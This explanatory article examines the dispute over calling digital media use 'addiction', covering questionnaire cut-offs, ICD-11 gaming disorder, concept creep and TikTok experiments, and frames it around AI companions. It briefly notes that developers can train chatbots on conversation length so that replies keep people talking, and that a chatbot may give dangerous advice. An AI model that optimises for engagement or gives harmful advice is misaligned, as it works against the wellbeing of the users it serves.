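# The word "addiction" for digital media, and what the dispute over it teaches about naming the harms of AI companions

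## What does it mean to call digital media use an addiction?

Digital addiction is a loose name for use of the internet, video games, social media or chatbots that a person struggles to control and that harms them. The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises one form of it, gaming disorder. People use the word much more broadly in everyday speech. They call themselves addicted to a phone, a television series or a daily word puzzle, and usually mean that they enjoy it and spend longer on it than they planned. Researchers and clinicians have disputed for thirty years whether the word suits digital media. Courts and lawmakers have since joined the dispute, which now extends to chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

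### The basic terms

In the stricter sense, an addiction is a lasting pattern of impaired control over a substance or behaviour that continues despite serious harm. For example, a man has an addiction if he has lost his driving licence and his job through drinking, has tried several times to stop, and still drinks every morning.

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. Gambling is the standard case. *A "Components" Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* (Griffiths, 2005) quotes a slot-machine player who missed only six or seven days of play in four or five years, most of them Christmas days when the player could not get to a machine.

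A habit is a behaviour that cues trigger automatically because a person has repeated it and found it rewarding. Someone who takes out a phone whenever the lift doors close has a habit. It need not involve craving, withdrawal or harm, and the person may barely notice it. Clinical writing has not always distinguished habit from addiction. One definition from 1988, which Griffiths cites, describes addictive behaviour as a "repetitive habit pattern" that raises the risk of disease or of personal and social problems. On that definition, an addiction differs from other habits mainly in its risk of harm.

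Problematic use is a wider category that includes any use that causes trouble in a person's life, whether or not it meets the criteria for an addiction. A pupil who watches videos until two in the morning and dozes through lessons has a problem, even if a week without the phone would cause no distress. The American Academy of Pediatrics prefers the term "problematic use" for young people's internet and social media use. In guidance from September 2024, it places addictive behaviour only at the far end of the range of problematic use and points out that use can crowd out sleep and exercise in someone without withdrawal symptoms.

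Functional impairment is damage to a person's work, study, relationships, health or self-care, and clinicians normally require it before they diagnose a disorder. A shop assistant who games through the night and loses the job after missing too many morning shifts is functionally impaired. Hours of use are a poor measure of impairment. *Problematic Digital Media Use and Addiction* (2022), a handbook chapter on adolescents, notes that one teenager may use social media very often without ill effect while another uses it less and suffers badly.

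### Six components and a score

Some questionnaires for digital addiction adapt the diagnostic criteria for gambling or gaming disorders. Others rest on a model that Griffiths adapted from earlier work on gambling. The model has six components: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Griffiths proposed them as a way to decide whether an activity is addictive in more than a metaphorical sense, by comparing it with drug addiction. All six must be present. Griffiths doubts that someone who can stop without ill effects is really addicted, or that an activity can be an addiction if it conflicts with nothing else in the person's life. On this account, an addiction takes away from life rather than adding to it as a healthy enthusiasm does.

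At the University of Bergen in Norway, Andreassen, Torsheim and colleagues turned the model into a short questionnaire (*Development of a Facebook Addiction Scale*, 2012). They wrote three statements for each component, with wording close to the diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling, and gave all 18 to 423 students. For each component, they kept the statement that correlated most strongly with the total of the others. Researchers later replaced "Facebook" with "social media" to make the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. Respondents rate how often each of the six statements has applied to them over the past year, from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30.

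| Component | Meaning in the model | What respondents rate (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thought, feeling and behaviour | Thinking a lot about social media or planning to use it |
| Mood modification | The person uses the activity for a thrill, for calm or for escape | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of the activity for the same effect | Feeling an urge to use it more and more |
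| Withdrawal | Stopping brings on unpleasant feelings or physical symptoms | Becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it |
| Conflict | The activity damages relationships, work, study or other interests, or the person is torn over it | Using it so much that work or studies suffer |
| Relapse | The person falls back into the old pattern after a break | Trying to cut down without success |

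The right-hand column describes much milder effects than the research behind the middle column. As evidence of tolerance, Griffiths cites an experiment in which playing slot machines raised the heart rates of both regular and occasional gamblers by about 22 beats a minute. The regular gamblers' heart rates began to fall as soon as they stopped playing, while the occasional gamblers' stayed up. Griffiths took this as a sign that regular gamblers must play faster or more often to get the same high. The evidence for withdrawal includes a study in which at least 65% of pathological gamblers reported physical symptoms such as insomnia, headaches or a racing heart. A student who feels an urge to scroll more and is restless without a phone may have much milder symptoms.

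Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score can be used to label a person addicted. Andreassen and colleagues suggested two cut-offs but tested neither. One was a rating of 3 or more on at least four statements, and the other, more conservative, was the same rating on all six. The University of Bergen's *New Research about Facebook Addiction*, a press release on the same work, gave a third, describing answers of "often" or "very often" (a 4 or a 5) on at least four statements as a possible sign of addiction.

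Bányai, Zsila and colleagues (2017), in *Problematic Social Media Use*, made the most careful attempt at a cut-off. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Hungarian pupils, mostly aged about 16, and analysed the 5,961 who used social media. They had no diagnosed patients to compare the scores with, so they used a statistical method that sorted the pupils into three groups with similar answers. They labelled the highest-scoring group, 4.5% of the pupils, "at-risk", and chose 19 as the total score that best reproduced it. Of the 273 pupils who scored 19 or more, 74 (27%) were false positives because they were not in the at-risk group, even though the groups and the scores were based on the same six answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot replace clinical validation, but they think it is better than an arbitrary threshold.

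Other researchers use a cut-off of 18. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder*, a survey of university students, does so with the caveat that no universally validated cut-off exists. A student who answers "sometimes", a 3, to every statement scores 18. She meets both of the 2012 paper's suggested criteria and the cut-off of 18, but not the press release's rule or a cut-off of 19.

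Adding up the answers also loses something that the model requires. Suppose another student answers "often" to five statements and "very rarely" to the one about work and studies. Her total is 21, which puts her in the at-risk range at every total anyone has proposed here, although she reports almost none of the only harm on the questionnaire. Griffiths's model would not count her as addicted unless the conflict showed up elsewhere, in her relationships for instance, and the scale has no question about that. (Griffiths is a co-author of the Hungarian study.)

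The scale still has some value. When Andreassen and colleagues repeated their questions three weeks later, the students' answers were fairly stable, with a correlation of .82. The at-risk pupils in Hungary had more depressive symptoms and lower self-esteem than their classmates, and spent about 34 hours a week on social media against 21 in the lowest-scoring group. But the score alone is not enough to establish that someone has an addiction, and a survey that treats it as a diagnosis can produce far more false positives than true ones when the condition is rare. In an example from Bányai and colleagues, 21 people in 1,000 have a disorder, and a test detects 80.5% of them and correctly clears 82.4% of everyone else. It flags about 17 true cases and 172 false ones, so only about one positive result in eleven is correct. Differences in tools and samples also help explain why published estimates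 of problematic social media use run from 1.6% among Nigerian undergraduates to 47% among Malaysian college students.

### From a joke to a diagnosis

In 1995 the Manhattan psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg made up the first "internet addiction disorder" as a prank to amuse colleagues, listing "voluntary or involuntary typing movements" among its symptoms. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997), a surprising number of those colleagues wrote back to confess that they had it. Goldberg set up an online support group, and hundreds of self-described addicts showed up.

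The psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for pathological gambling into one of the first measures of internet addiction. Some early screening tools were cruder. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, their designers took existing questionnaires about substance use and replaced "alcohol" with "internet". In 2008 the psychiatrist Jerald Block argued in an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that internet addiction belonged in the profession's diagnostic manual. In *Is Internet Addiction a Real Thing?*, a New Yorker article, Konnikova writes that Block held that a decade of research had found the same excessive use, tolerance, withdrawal and damage as in substance addictions, along with high relapse rates.

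That manual is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Its fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. It left out internet addiction but included a narrower condition, internet gaming disorder, in a section for conditions that need further study. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* lists the nine proposed criteria: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to stop, gaming to escape a low mood, loss of other interests, continued play despite harm, lying about play, and a lost or endangered relationship, job or education. Most of them overlap with Griffiths's components. A person needs to meet only five of the nine within 12 months, so someone can qualify without any damage to work, study or relationships.

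WHO went further. It maintains the *International Classification of Diseases*, which health systems around the world use to record illness, and by 2015 a draft of the eleventh revision, ICD-11, included gaming disorder. In November 2016 a group of 26 scholars wrote to WHO to ask for its removal. The published letter, by Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017), in *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*, grants that some players have serious problems because of the time they spend on games. Its authors doubted that a new disorder was the right explanation. They made these objections:

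- Research was of low quality, and studies of actual patients were few and small.
- Criteria borrowed from substance use and gambling treated ordinary behaviour in keen players as symptoms, such as thinking a lot about games or playing to improve one's mood.
- Heavy gaming might be a way of coping with another condition, in which case the wrong diagnosis could lead to worse treatment.
- A moral panic about games might lead doctors to apply the diagnosis too early and to treat many children who had no disorder.
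- A formal diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy children. It could also become a means of controlling them, as had already happened in countries where children were forced into "gaming-addiction camps" and reports of abuse followed.

Defenders of the diagnosis based their case on the people coming to clinics. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019), an article in WHO's own *Bulletin*, describes a Japanese treatment centre where 241 of 269 patients with internet addiction had gaming as their main problem. Sophia Achab, who runs a behavioural addiction programme in Geneva, recalled a 22-year-old man who had dropped out of school, played 18 hours a day and developed blood clots in his legs from sitting still. Clinicians complained that they could not plan treatment well or track how common the condition was without an agreed definition. Vladimir Poznyak, WHO's expert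 on addictive behaviours, doubted that the diagnosis would lead to overdiagnosis and stigma.

Many of the letter's signatories returned to the subject in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018). They acknowledged that most of the ten commentaries on their earlier paper had argued for the diagnosis, but they still urged caution. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted ICD-11 with gaming disorder in it on 25 May 2019, and it came into effect in January 2022.

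The ICD-11 definition has three parts: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating play despite negative consequences. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that the pattern must be severe enough to cause significant impairment and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. Tolerance, withdrawal, lying and escapism are not among the criteria. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) review later research in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* and conclude that the emphasis on impairment sets a higher bar than the DSM-5 proposal. This partly addresses the concern about healthy enthusiasts.

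The evidence does not settle whether gaming disorder is a condition in its own right. Musetti and colleagues report that brain-imaging studies mostly find similarities with gambling and substance disorders, which supports WHO's classification. They also describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, in which the researchers concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other disorders, especially mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In another study, 60.4% of the participants with a diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later. That is hard to reconcile with a disorder that is supposed to be lasting, though the sample included many mild cases.

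The two manuals still differ. Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5 recognises as a clinical disorder, and the current text revision, DSM-5-TR, still lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further research. ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Neither manual includes social media addiction. *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2024), a review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, treats problematic social media use as a possible future addition, alongside compulsive shopping and compulsive sexual behaviour. A clinician who suspects such an addiction has no agreed criteria to apply, as the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza explained in a talk reported by the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper.

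### Products that hold attention

Diagnostic manuals classify what happens to a person, but much of the public argument is about what companies make. An engagement-optimised product is one that a company designs or trains to increase how long or how often people use it. Companies commonly show two versions of a feature to different users, measure which group stays longer or returns sooner, and keep that group's version. In a social media feed, engineers can also set the ranking software to favour the posts that each user is most likely to watch, click or answer. Achab told Humphreys that virtual rewards in games, which often come in "loot boxes", lead players to "rack up the hours". People often call such features addictive design. The phrase describes the product, and most of its users may never develop anything a clinician would diagnose.

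An AI companion is a chatbot made or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are designed as companions, such as Replika, which its maker markets as a friend. A general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes one when somebody talks over the day with it every evening. Companions and engagement-optimised products overlap only partly. A developer can train a chatbot on signals such as the length of conversations, so that its replies tend to keep people talking, but a lonely user may also come to rely on a chatbot that nobody trained to do this. Researchers have begun to write addiction scales for chatbots too, so the dispute over the word "addiction" now extends to them.

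Critics of the word "addiction" argue that it makes ordinary digital media use sound like an illness. They also argue that it can hide severe harm or make it seem trivial.

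## How can one word both exaggerate and play down harm?

Both complaints can be right, because a word with a wide range of meanings can exaggerate one case and play down another. Suppose someone hears that two colleagues are "addicted" to their phones and pictures a moderately serious problem in each case. One colleague just scrolls a lot at lunch, while the other stays up until four most nights and is about to lose her job. The listener overestimates the first colleague's problem and underestimates the second's.

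Critics have made parts of this argument in clinical journals, advice to parents and policy essays. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinicians set a high threshold for addiction, which includes lasting loss of control and serious harm.
2. In everyday speech, and in some research, people apply the word to anyone who uses a product a lot.
3. Listeners carry the clinical seriousness over to these people, so ordinary use sounds like an illness. This is the overstatement.
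4. The word also leads people to underestimate or overlook harm. This is the understatement, and it can happen in four ways:
   - Dilution: loose use weakens the word until a severe addiction sounds no worse than a fondness for chocolate.
   - Threshold: strict use covers only the extreme end, so people overlook harm that falls short of it.
   - Content: the word is about losing control over use, so it misses harm from what a user sees or is told.
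   - Blame: the word locates the fault in the user and draws attention away from the product.

These steps rely on different meanings of the word. Dilution happens only if people use it loosely, whereas the threshold problem arises only if they use it strictly, so a critic cannot fairly accuse the same speaker of both. But both problems can occur in a public debate where doctors, parents and lawyers use the word in different ways.

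### Ordinary use and the clinical threshold

Few people dispute that the clinical threshold for addiction is high. In a 2026 essay, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much proposed social media regulation, separates addiction from both habit and dependence. In dependence, the body has adapted to a substance and reacts when the supply stops. Someone who gives up coffee and has a headache for two days was dependent on caffeine, and patients can become dependent on beta blockers, but nobody calls them addicts. The essay then claims that a person who finds it hard to put down TikTok "almost certainly has an unhealthy habit". The distinction does not establish that, because whether the person has a habit or an addiction depends on what happens when they try to stop and on how the use harms them. The essay also accepts that some people suffer real impairment.

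People also often use "addiction" loosely. *You're not actually addicted to your smartphone*, in BBC Science Focus, describes how people confuse the word's everyday sense with its clinical one. David Moschella makes a similar point in *Living Online Is a Societal Phase, Not a Dangerous Addiction*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, as part of a series that examines criticisms of the technology industry. He argues that "technology addiction" has no fixed meaning because people use "addiction" for everything from ruinous dependence to harmless pleasures.

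Researchers have stretched the word too. Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, warned that their field's methods could produce an unlimited list of "new" behavioural addictions. Researchers who already assume an activity is addictive can turn the criteria for drug addiction into a questionnaire and find people who score highly, but this procedure cannot show that their assumption is wrong. Billieux and colleagues feared that such studies would lead people to dismiss all research on behavioural addiction, and they urged researchers to study the psychological processes behind each behaviour instead of just ticking off criteria.

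Several of the same researchers then joined Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017), who proposed a stricter definition in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* A later study of gaming scales, *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, gives the wording. The behaviour must be repeated, cause significant harm or distress that impairs the person's functioning, and persist over a significant period without the person reducing it. The proposal also ruled out four kinds of case:

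- Another disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour better.
- The impairment comes from a potentially harmful activity that the person has willingly chosen, such as high-level sport.
- The person is going through a period of intense involvement that takes time from other things but causes no significant impairment or distress.
- The person is using the behaviour to cope.

Griffiths, whose six-component model was one of the targets, replied in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017). He pointed out that people with drug or alcohol addictions began willingly, that many are also depressed, and that many use the substance to cope. If clinicians applied the same exclusions to them, hardly anyone would count as addicted. This is a strong objection, and in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), the critics Billieux, van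 Rooij and colleagues narrowed the coping exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. They kept the exclusion for willing choice so that hobbies and passions would not count as addictions.

Griffiths did not object to excluding people who are intensely involved but not impaired. He also argued that published rates of behavioural addiction are probably too high, because questionnaires based on his model can classify people as addicted without all six components. So a leading defender of the concept of behavioural addiction and its critics agree that a keen player who suffers no harm is not an addict. The critics are therefore right that the word exaggerates harm when someone infers addiction from hours alone.

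### What happens to a word as it widens

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual widening of words for harm "concept creep". The abstract of his paper, which Heterodox Academy reproduces, gives six examples: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) distinguishes two directions of creep. A concept creeps horizontally when people extend it to new kinds of things, as when "addiction" spread from drugs to gambling and gaming, and vertically when they extend it to milder cases.

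Overstatement and dilution are competing predictions about what happens as people apply "addiction" to milder cases. If the word keeps its force, those cases will sound worse than they are, and if it loses force, severe cases will sound milder than they are. Both errors can occur together, as with the two colleagues, but more of one means less of the other.

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, traced how the meaning of "addiction" widened. They trained a language model on 825,628 abstracts from psychology journals and about 250,000 general texts, including fiction, newspapers and magazines. The model places words close together when they occur in similar contexts. In the psychology abstracts from the 1980s, the nearest neighbours of "addiction" included "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone". By the 2010s, "internet", "gaming" and "cybersex"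 had joined the list. In the general texts, the word was still used mostly about drugs, and its neighbours in the 2010s included "heroin", "painkiller" and "rehab".

More recent work also does not show that the public has carelessly stretched a precise term. Iacob and Uban (2026), in *A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media*, found that since 2010 the contexts of "addiction" have become more varied in psychology abstracts and less varied in Reddit comments. But their measure doesn't capture how seriously people use the word. If thousands of Reddit users all called a game addictive in the same joking way, the word would score low on variety.

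*Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl, Bucur and Podina, 2025) measured a term's severity by scoring how negative and emotionally intense the five words on either side of it were. In *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023, general terms such as "mental illness" kept their severity, even though people were calling milder experiences disorders. The researchers compare this to how people can call a three-legged animal a dog and still picture dogs with four legs. If "addiction" works the same way, calling a heavy user addicted will make them sound like a typical addict, which supports the charge that the word overstates harm.

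But "addiction" may not work the same way. Pisl and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, which found that the word's severity had fallen in a broad collection of American writing, and this supports dilution. The method is not very precise, though. The two studies found opposite trends for "worry", and Pisl and colleagues suspect that differences between collections of text may be larger than the changes they were trying to detect.

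The best evidence for dilution comes from experiments on other words. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about severe examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, about marginal examples, or about a mixture. The broadened concepts seemed less serious. Applying "addiction" to digital media probably dilutes the word in the same way, but this is unproven. The experiments didn't test "addiction", and a few examples in a study may have a different effect from decades of casual speech.

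### The paediatricians' comparison

The American Academy of Pediatrics sets out its case for "problematic media use" in a comparison with "addiction". The version updated in July 2025 makes five points, paraphrased here:

| "Problematic media use" | "Addiction" |
|---|---|
| Common kinds of internet use have both risks and benefits | Alcohol and other substances have no health benefits |
| Medical and research communities accept the term | The term is stigmatising and alarmist |
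| It describes a broad range of difficulties | It describes only the extreme end of the range |
| It recognises that "sticky" design keeps people online | It blames the child and not the design |
| Support and better digital skills can solve the problem | The term makes young people feel less able to change, and hopeless |

The point about benefits is weak because an activity can do people good and still be addictive for some of them, as researchers have claimed of exercise. Also, the closest comparison for social media is gambling, not alcohol.

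The point about accepted terms is only partly right. Many researchers prefer "problematic", but WHO places gaming disorder among its "disorders due to addictive behaviours". Kuntz (2026) notes in the *Psychiatric Times* article *Engineered Addiction* that social media could fit a residual category in the same group. *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?*, from Neuroscience News, points out that even the American Psychiatric Association's website offers information on "social media addiction".

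The Academy's point about range, which is the threshold problem, is stronger. The warning signs it lists include falling grades, avoiding friends in person, and using devices as the main way to calm down. A teenager can show all three and still be able to stop. If her parents ask only whether she is addicted, the correct answer is no, and they may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Blame is harder to assess, because people use the word both to describe a person ("she is addicted") and to accuse a product ("this app is addictive"), as lawyers have done in cases against technology companies. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks the word's effect depends on how widely people apply it. In *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (2026), a guest article for the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, she argues that the case against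 platforms is stronger when people reserve "addiction" for the few children whose use is compulsive and impairing. She thinks applying it to average use weakens that case and turns attention from design to individual diagnosis. So some ways of using the word risk blaming the user, but blame isn't part of its meaning. Experiments are needed to find out whether listeners do blame the user, or lose hope as the Academy's last point suggests.

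The comparison leaves out harm from content, although the American Academy of Pediatrics says in other guidance that the risks depend partly on what a young person views. In her article, Nesi describes studying adolescents with suicidal thoughts in a hospital unit. Many had histories of abuse, neglect or bullying. Some used social media in unremarkable ways, but a few had feeds full of posts and memes about suicide, some of which romanticised it. She found it very hard to argue that this had not contributed to their symptoms.

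None of the criteria for addiction concerns what was on the screen. Someone can reject the word "addiction" and still acknowledge harm from content, as Moschella does in his essay for ITIF. He argues that heavy technology use is not a dangerous addiction, but he also cites Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, as an example of how targeted content can overwhelm a child.

### Ten thousand users

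To count the errors, suppose an app has 10,000 users in five groups. Strictly, an addict is someone with lasting loss of control and serious impairment, but the word is also used loosely for anyone who uses the app a lot.

| Group | Users | Strict meaning | Loose meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or moderate use, no harm | 8,480 | Rightly left out | Rightly left out |
| Heavy use, no harm | 1,200 | Rightly left out | Wrongly included |
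| Heavy use that costs sleep or grades, but falls short of addiction | 240 | Missed | Included |
| Heavy use with lasting loss of control and serious impairment | 60 | Included | Included |
| Brief use, severe harm from something they saw or were told | 20 | Missed | Missed |

The app has harmed 320 people. The strict meaning of "addiction" covers 60 of them and nobody who was unharmed, but it misses the other 260, or 81%. A clinician who declines to diagnose those 260 with an addiction has done nothing wrong. A company, journalist or regulator who treats the number of addicts as the number of people harmed has made a mistake.

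Under the loose meaning, 1,500 people count as addicted. They include 300 of the 320 people who have come to harm, but the other 1,200 (80%) are fine. Only 60 of the 1,500, or 4%, have the severe condition that people once associated with the word. Anyone who learned what "addiction" meant by meeting these 1,500 people would conclude that it was usually not serious, which is how dilution could happen.

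Neither meaning covers the 20 people who were severely harmed after brief use. One might have seen posts that encouraged self-harm, and another might have followed dangerous advice from a chatbot. A study that compared addicted users with everyone else would count these 20 in the healthy comparison group. A time limit would also do little to help them.

Different numbers would change the size of the other errors. If only 50 people used the app heavily without harm, the loose meaning would be right most of the time. But the 20 would fall outside both categories whatever the numbers, because one is defined by loss of control and the other by amount of use. Real groups also overlap more than these do. Nesi's patients may have been both unable to stop scrolling and harmed by what they saw, in which case a diagnosis of addiction would describe only part of their trouble.

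### Mild addictions and missed diagnoses

Defenders of the word can reply that addiction comes in degrees. In an essay on technology addiction, Axbom argues that an addiction can be mild, moderate or severe, and that a mild one deserves attention because it may get worse. Clinicians already grade gambling disorder this way. According to UW PACC's *What are Young People Doing Online* (2026), a University of Washington presentation, meeting four or five of the nine criteria is mild, six or seven is moderate, and eight or nine is severe. Grading also seems to suit gaming. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (2025), a study of German adolescents, found that symptoms lay on a continuum and did not mark off a separate class of people.

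In the example, a mild level of addiction could include the 240 people who lose sleep or get lower grades because of their use. The whole category would then contain 300 people, all of them harmed, and the threshold problem would disappear. Dilution would also be less of a worry, since "severe addiction" could still describe the worst cases.

This works only if a mild addiction still requires impairment. Axbom reproduces a list of eleven symptoms, at least two of which are needed for a diagnosis. The list includes craving something and using it for longer than intended, so a contented heavy user could qualify. If 300 of the 1,200 unharmed heavy users did, the category would grow to 600 people, half of them unharmed. People also tend to leave out the grade in conversation. Axbom concedes that many people associate "addiction" with its severe forms, and suggests that it would sometimes be better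 to talk about severity instead of using the word.

So grading can solve the threshold problem among careful speakers, and it reduces the risk of dilution. Of the four routes to understatement, harm from content is the only one it does not reduce at all. The 20 people in the last group do not have even a mild addiction, however severe their injuries. Blame remains a risk, depending on how people use the word.

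The other reply is that refusing the word also harms people. Haslam and colleagues are often cited for the drawbacks of concept creep, but they also describe its benefits. They say that treating serious gambling problems as addictions acknowledged how serious they were and made new kinds of help possible. They also describe research in which people with broader ideas of mental disorder had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. The Cato Institute objects to a formal diagnosis of social media addiction partly because it would trigger insurance coverage in the United States, but for a patient who cannot work or study, that coverage is a reason to support the diagnosis.

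How much a diagnosis would help depends on whether intervention works. Gullo, Wood and Saunders see a public health benefit in recognising new behavioural addictions if intervention can improve outcomes, and they want criteria that guard against turning normal problems of living into disorders. The American Academy of Pediatrics reported in 2024 that no intervention for problematic internet use had been validated. Doctors can still screen for problems without mentioning addiction. The Academy recommends a three-question screen, followed by an 18-question version if the result is positive, and then a plan for the areas where the child is struggling.

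Many people may also recover without treatment. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), a review that supports a common approach to addictive behaviours, cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary. It also acknowledges that the field lacks rigorous long-term data on stability and impairment. This is a reason for caution about applying the word to the 240 milder cases, many of whom might improve by themselves, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from the 60 who lost control long ago and are being seriously harmed. Nesi, who rejects the label for the vast majority of users, thinks it may be right for people like these.

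## Does heavy social media use behave like an addiction?

The answer depends on which feature of addiction researchers look for. Neuroscientists have tested whether people pursue social media the way people with a drug addiction pursue drugs. Economists have measured how much more people use it than they would choose in advance, and psychologists have mostly used questionnaires to count symptoms.

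### How hard people will work for TikTok

Smokers often crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed an explanation, incentive sensitisation theory, which separates wanting from liking. Wanting, the pull of a reward, depends mainly on dopamine, while liking, the pleasure of getting it, depends mostly on other brain chemicals. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly sensitive, while liking stays the same or fades. Many researchers also think drug use gradually turns from a choice into a compulsion, so people carry on even when the drug stops being rewarding.

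Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested these ideas on TikTok. If using it resembles a drug addiction, they reasoned, three signs should appear:

- **Raised wanting:** people want TikTok more than other entertainment, and people who feel addicted to it want it more than those who don't.
- **Wanting parted from liking:** people want TikTok more than their enjoyment of it would explain.
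- **Persistence:** people who feel addicted keep pursuing TikTok when it gets worse.

The researchers measured wanting by whether people would work for time on TikTok. In each round, a participant saw an offer, such as five points for clicking a mouse at 90% of their top speed for 17 seconds. Anyone who refused waited for the same number of seconds and received one point. The researchers told participants that more points would mean more time on TikTok and less time reading magazines during a later waiting period, but everyone got the same time on each. They measured liking by asking people, while they were using the app, how pleasant it was.

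A statistical model then separated each person's sensitivity to reward and to effort from a general readiness to accept offers, which the researchers call acceptance bias. In the version that fitted best, the cost of effort rose with its square:

*value of an offer = (reward sensitivity × reward) − (effort sensitivity × effort²)*

*chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(bias + value))*

The bias is their measure of wanting. If an offer has a value of zero, someone with a bias of 0 accepts it half the time and someone with a bias of 1 accepts it 73% of the time.

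In the first experiment, 95 adults aged 18 to 27 worked for access to TikTok in one session and to Netflix in another, about a week apart. The comparison with Netflix was meant to separate the effect of TikTok's design from the appeal of entertainment in general. The second experiment was online and included 235 adults, 122 who had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 who had disagreed. They worked for access to both ordinary TikTok and a greyscale version without sound, which people in a pilot study had found much less pleasant.

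The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a difference with how likely they are if there is none. A factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if there is a difference, and a factor of 1/3 means they are three times as likely if there is none. By convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is only "anecdotal" evidence, and one between 1/10 and 1/3 is "moderate" evidence of no difference. The last column of the table gives the probability that someone who started at 50% should assign to a difference after seeing the data.

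| Comparison | Bayes factor | Probability of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting: TikTok and Netflix | 0.341 | 25% |
| Wanting: self-described addicts and controls | 0.668 | 40% |
| Wanting: ordinary and greyscale, silent TikTok | 0.151 | 13% |
| Gap between wanting and liking: TikTok and Netflix | 145.5 | 99% |
| Gap between wanting and liking: self-described addicts and controls | 0.281 | 22% |
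| Loss of wanting when TikTok got worse: self-described addicts and controls | 1.137 | 53% |

The one strong result was that the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok than for Netflix. The gap was larger because people liked TikTok less. They wanted the two about equally, whereas the addiction account predicts that wanting should grow. People who felt addicted also liked ordinary TikTok more than the controls did (a Bayes factor of 48), which does not fit the idea that they crave something they have stopped enjoying. None of the three signs was related to scores on the Bergen scale.

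The results for persistence did not fit the prediction either. Gunschera and colleagues had predicted that when TikTok got worse, wanting would fall less among self-described addicts than among controls. It appeared to fall more, but the Bayes factor for a difference in either direction was 1.137, which is inconclusive. For the predicted difference alone, the Bayes factor was 0.108, meaning the data were about nine times as likely if there was no such difference.

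The evidence about wanting is weaker. Someone who began undecided about whether self-described addicts and other people differ in how much they want TikTok should still put the chance of a difference at 40% after seeing the data. The best estimate was a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, with self-described addicts wanting it more, judging by the signs of the paper's other group comparisons. The data were compatible with a difference of up to 0.40. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.5, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

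It is also unclear how well the task measures wanting. People found greyscale, silent TikTok much less pleasant, by about one standard deviation, yet they worked just as hard for it. This was true across the whole sample, about half of whom did not feel addicted. The bias may barely respond to what the reward is worth, which is more likely than everyone pursuing TikTok regardless of its quality. The bias is designed to be separate from a person's sensitivity to the size of the reward, and some participants may have clicked just to win points or to avoid sitting idle. If the measure missed such a large drop in quality, it could also have missed a difference between TikTok and Netflix. A comparison group with gambling disorder would have helped show whether the task can detect an addiction at all.

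Researchers also disagree about whether persistence is a sign of drug addiction. Gunschera and colleagues cite work by Hogarth, who found that drug users seeking treatment could still adjust their behaviour when a reward lost its value. They also acknowledge that they did not test other processes involved in addiction, such as reactions to cues. Some brain-imaging evidence on cues does suggest a similarity to addiction. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* reports that problematic use of social networking sites was associated with stronger responses in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, to cues from those sites. The review describes its conclusions as tentative because the regions involved varied from study to study.

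### Using more than one would choose

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, use a two-part definition from economics that makes no claim about the brain. Habit formation means that using something now makes a person use more of it later. This is broader than the psychologist's idea of a habit, since the later use need not be automatic. A self-control problem means that a person plans to use less in future but then fails to. A smoker who plans every evening to quit the next day but never does has a self-control problem, and because of habit formation, each day's smoking makes the next day's cigarettes harder to refuse.

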